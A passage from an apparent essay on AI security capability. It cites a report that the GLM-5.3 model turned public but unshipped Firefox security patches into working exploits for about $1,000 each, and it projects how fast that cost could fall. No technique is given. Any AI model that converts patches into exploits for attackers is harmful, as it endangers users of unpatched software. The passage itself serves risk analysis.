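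The value of the delay depends on what defenders did with it. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* asked in April how much of the most important software people could repair with months of private access, and what would never get fixed. Repairs can also help attackers. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. If the price of that task falls 5- to 10-fold a year, as benchmark prices have, it will reach $100 in 12 to 17 months.
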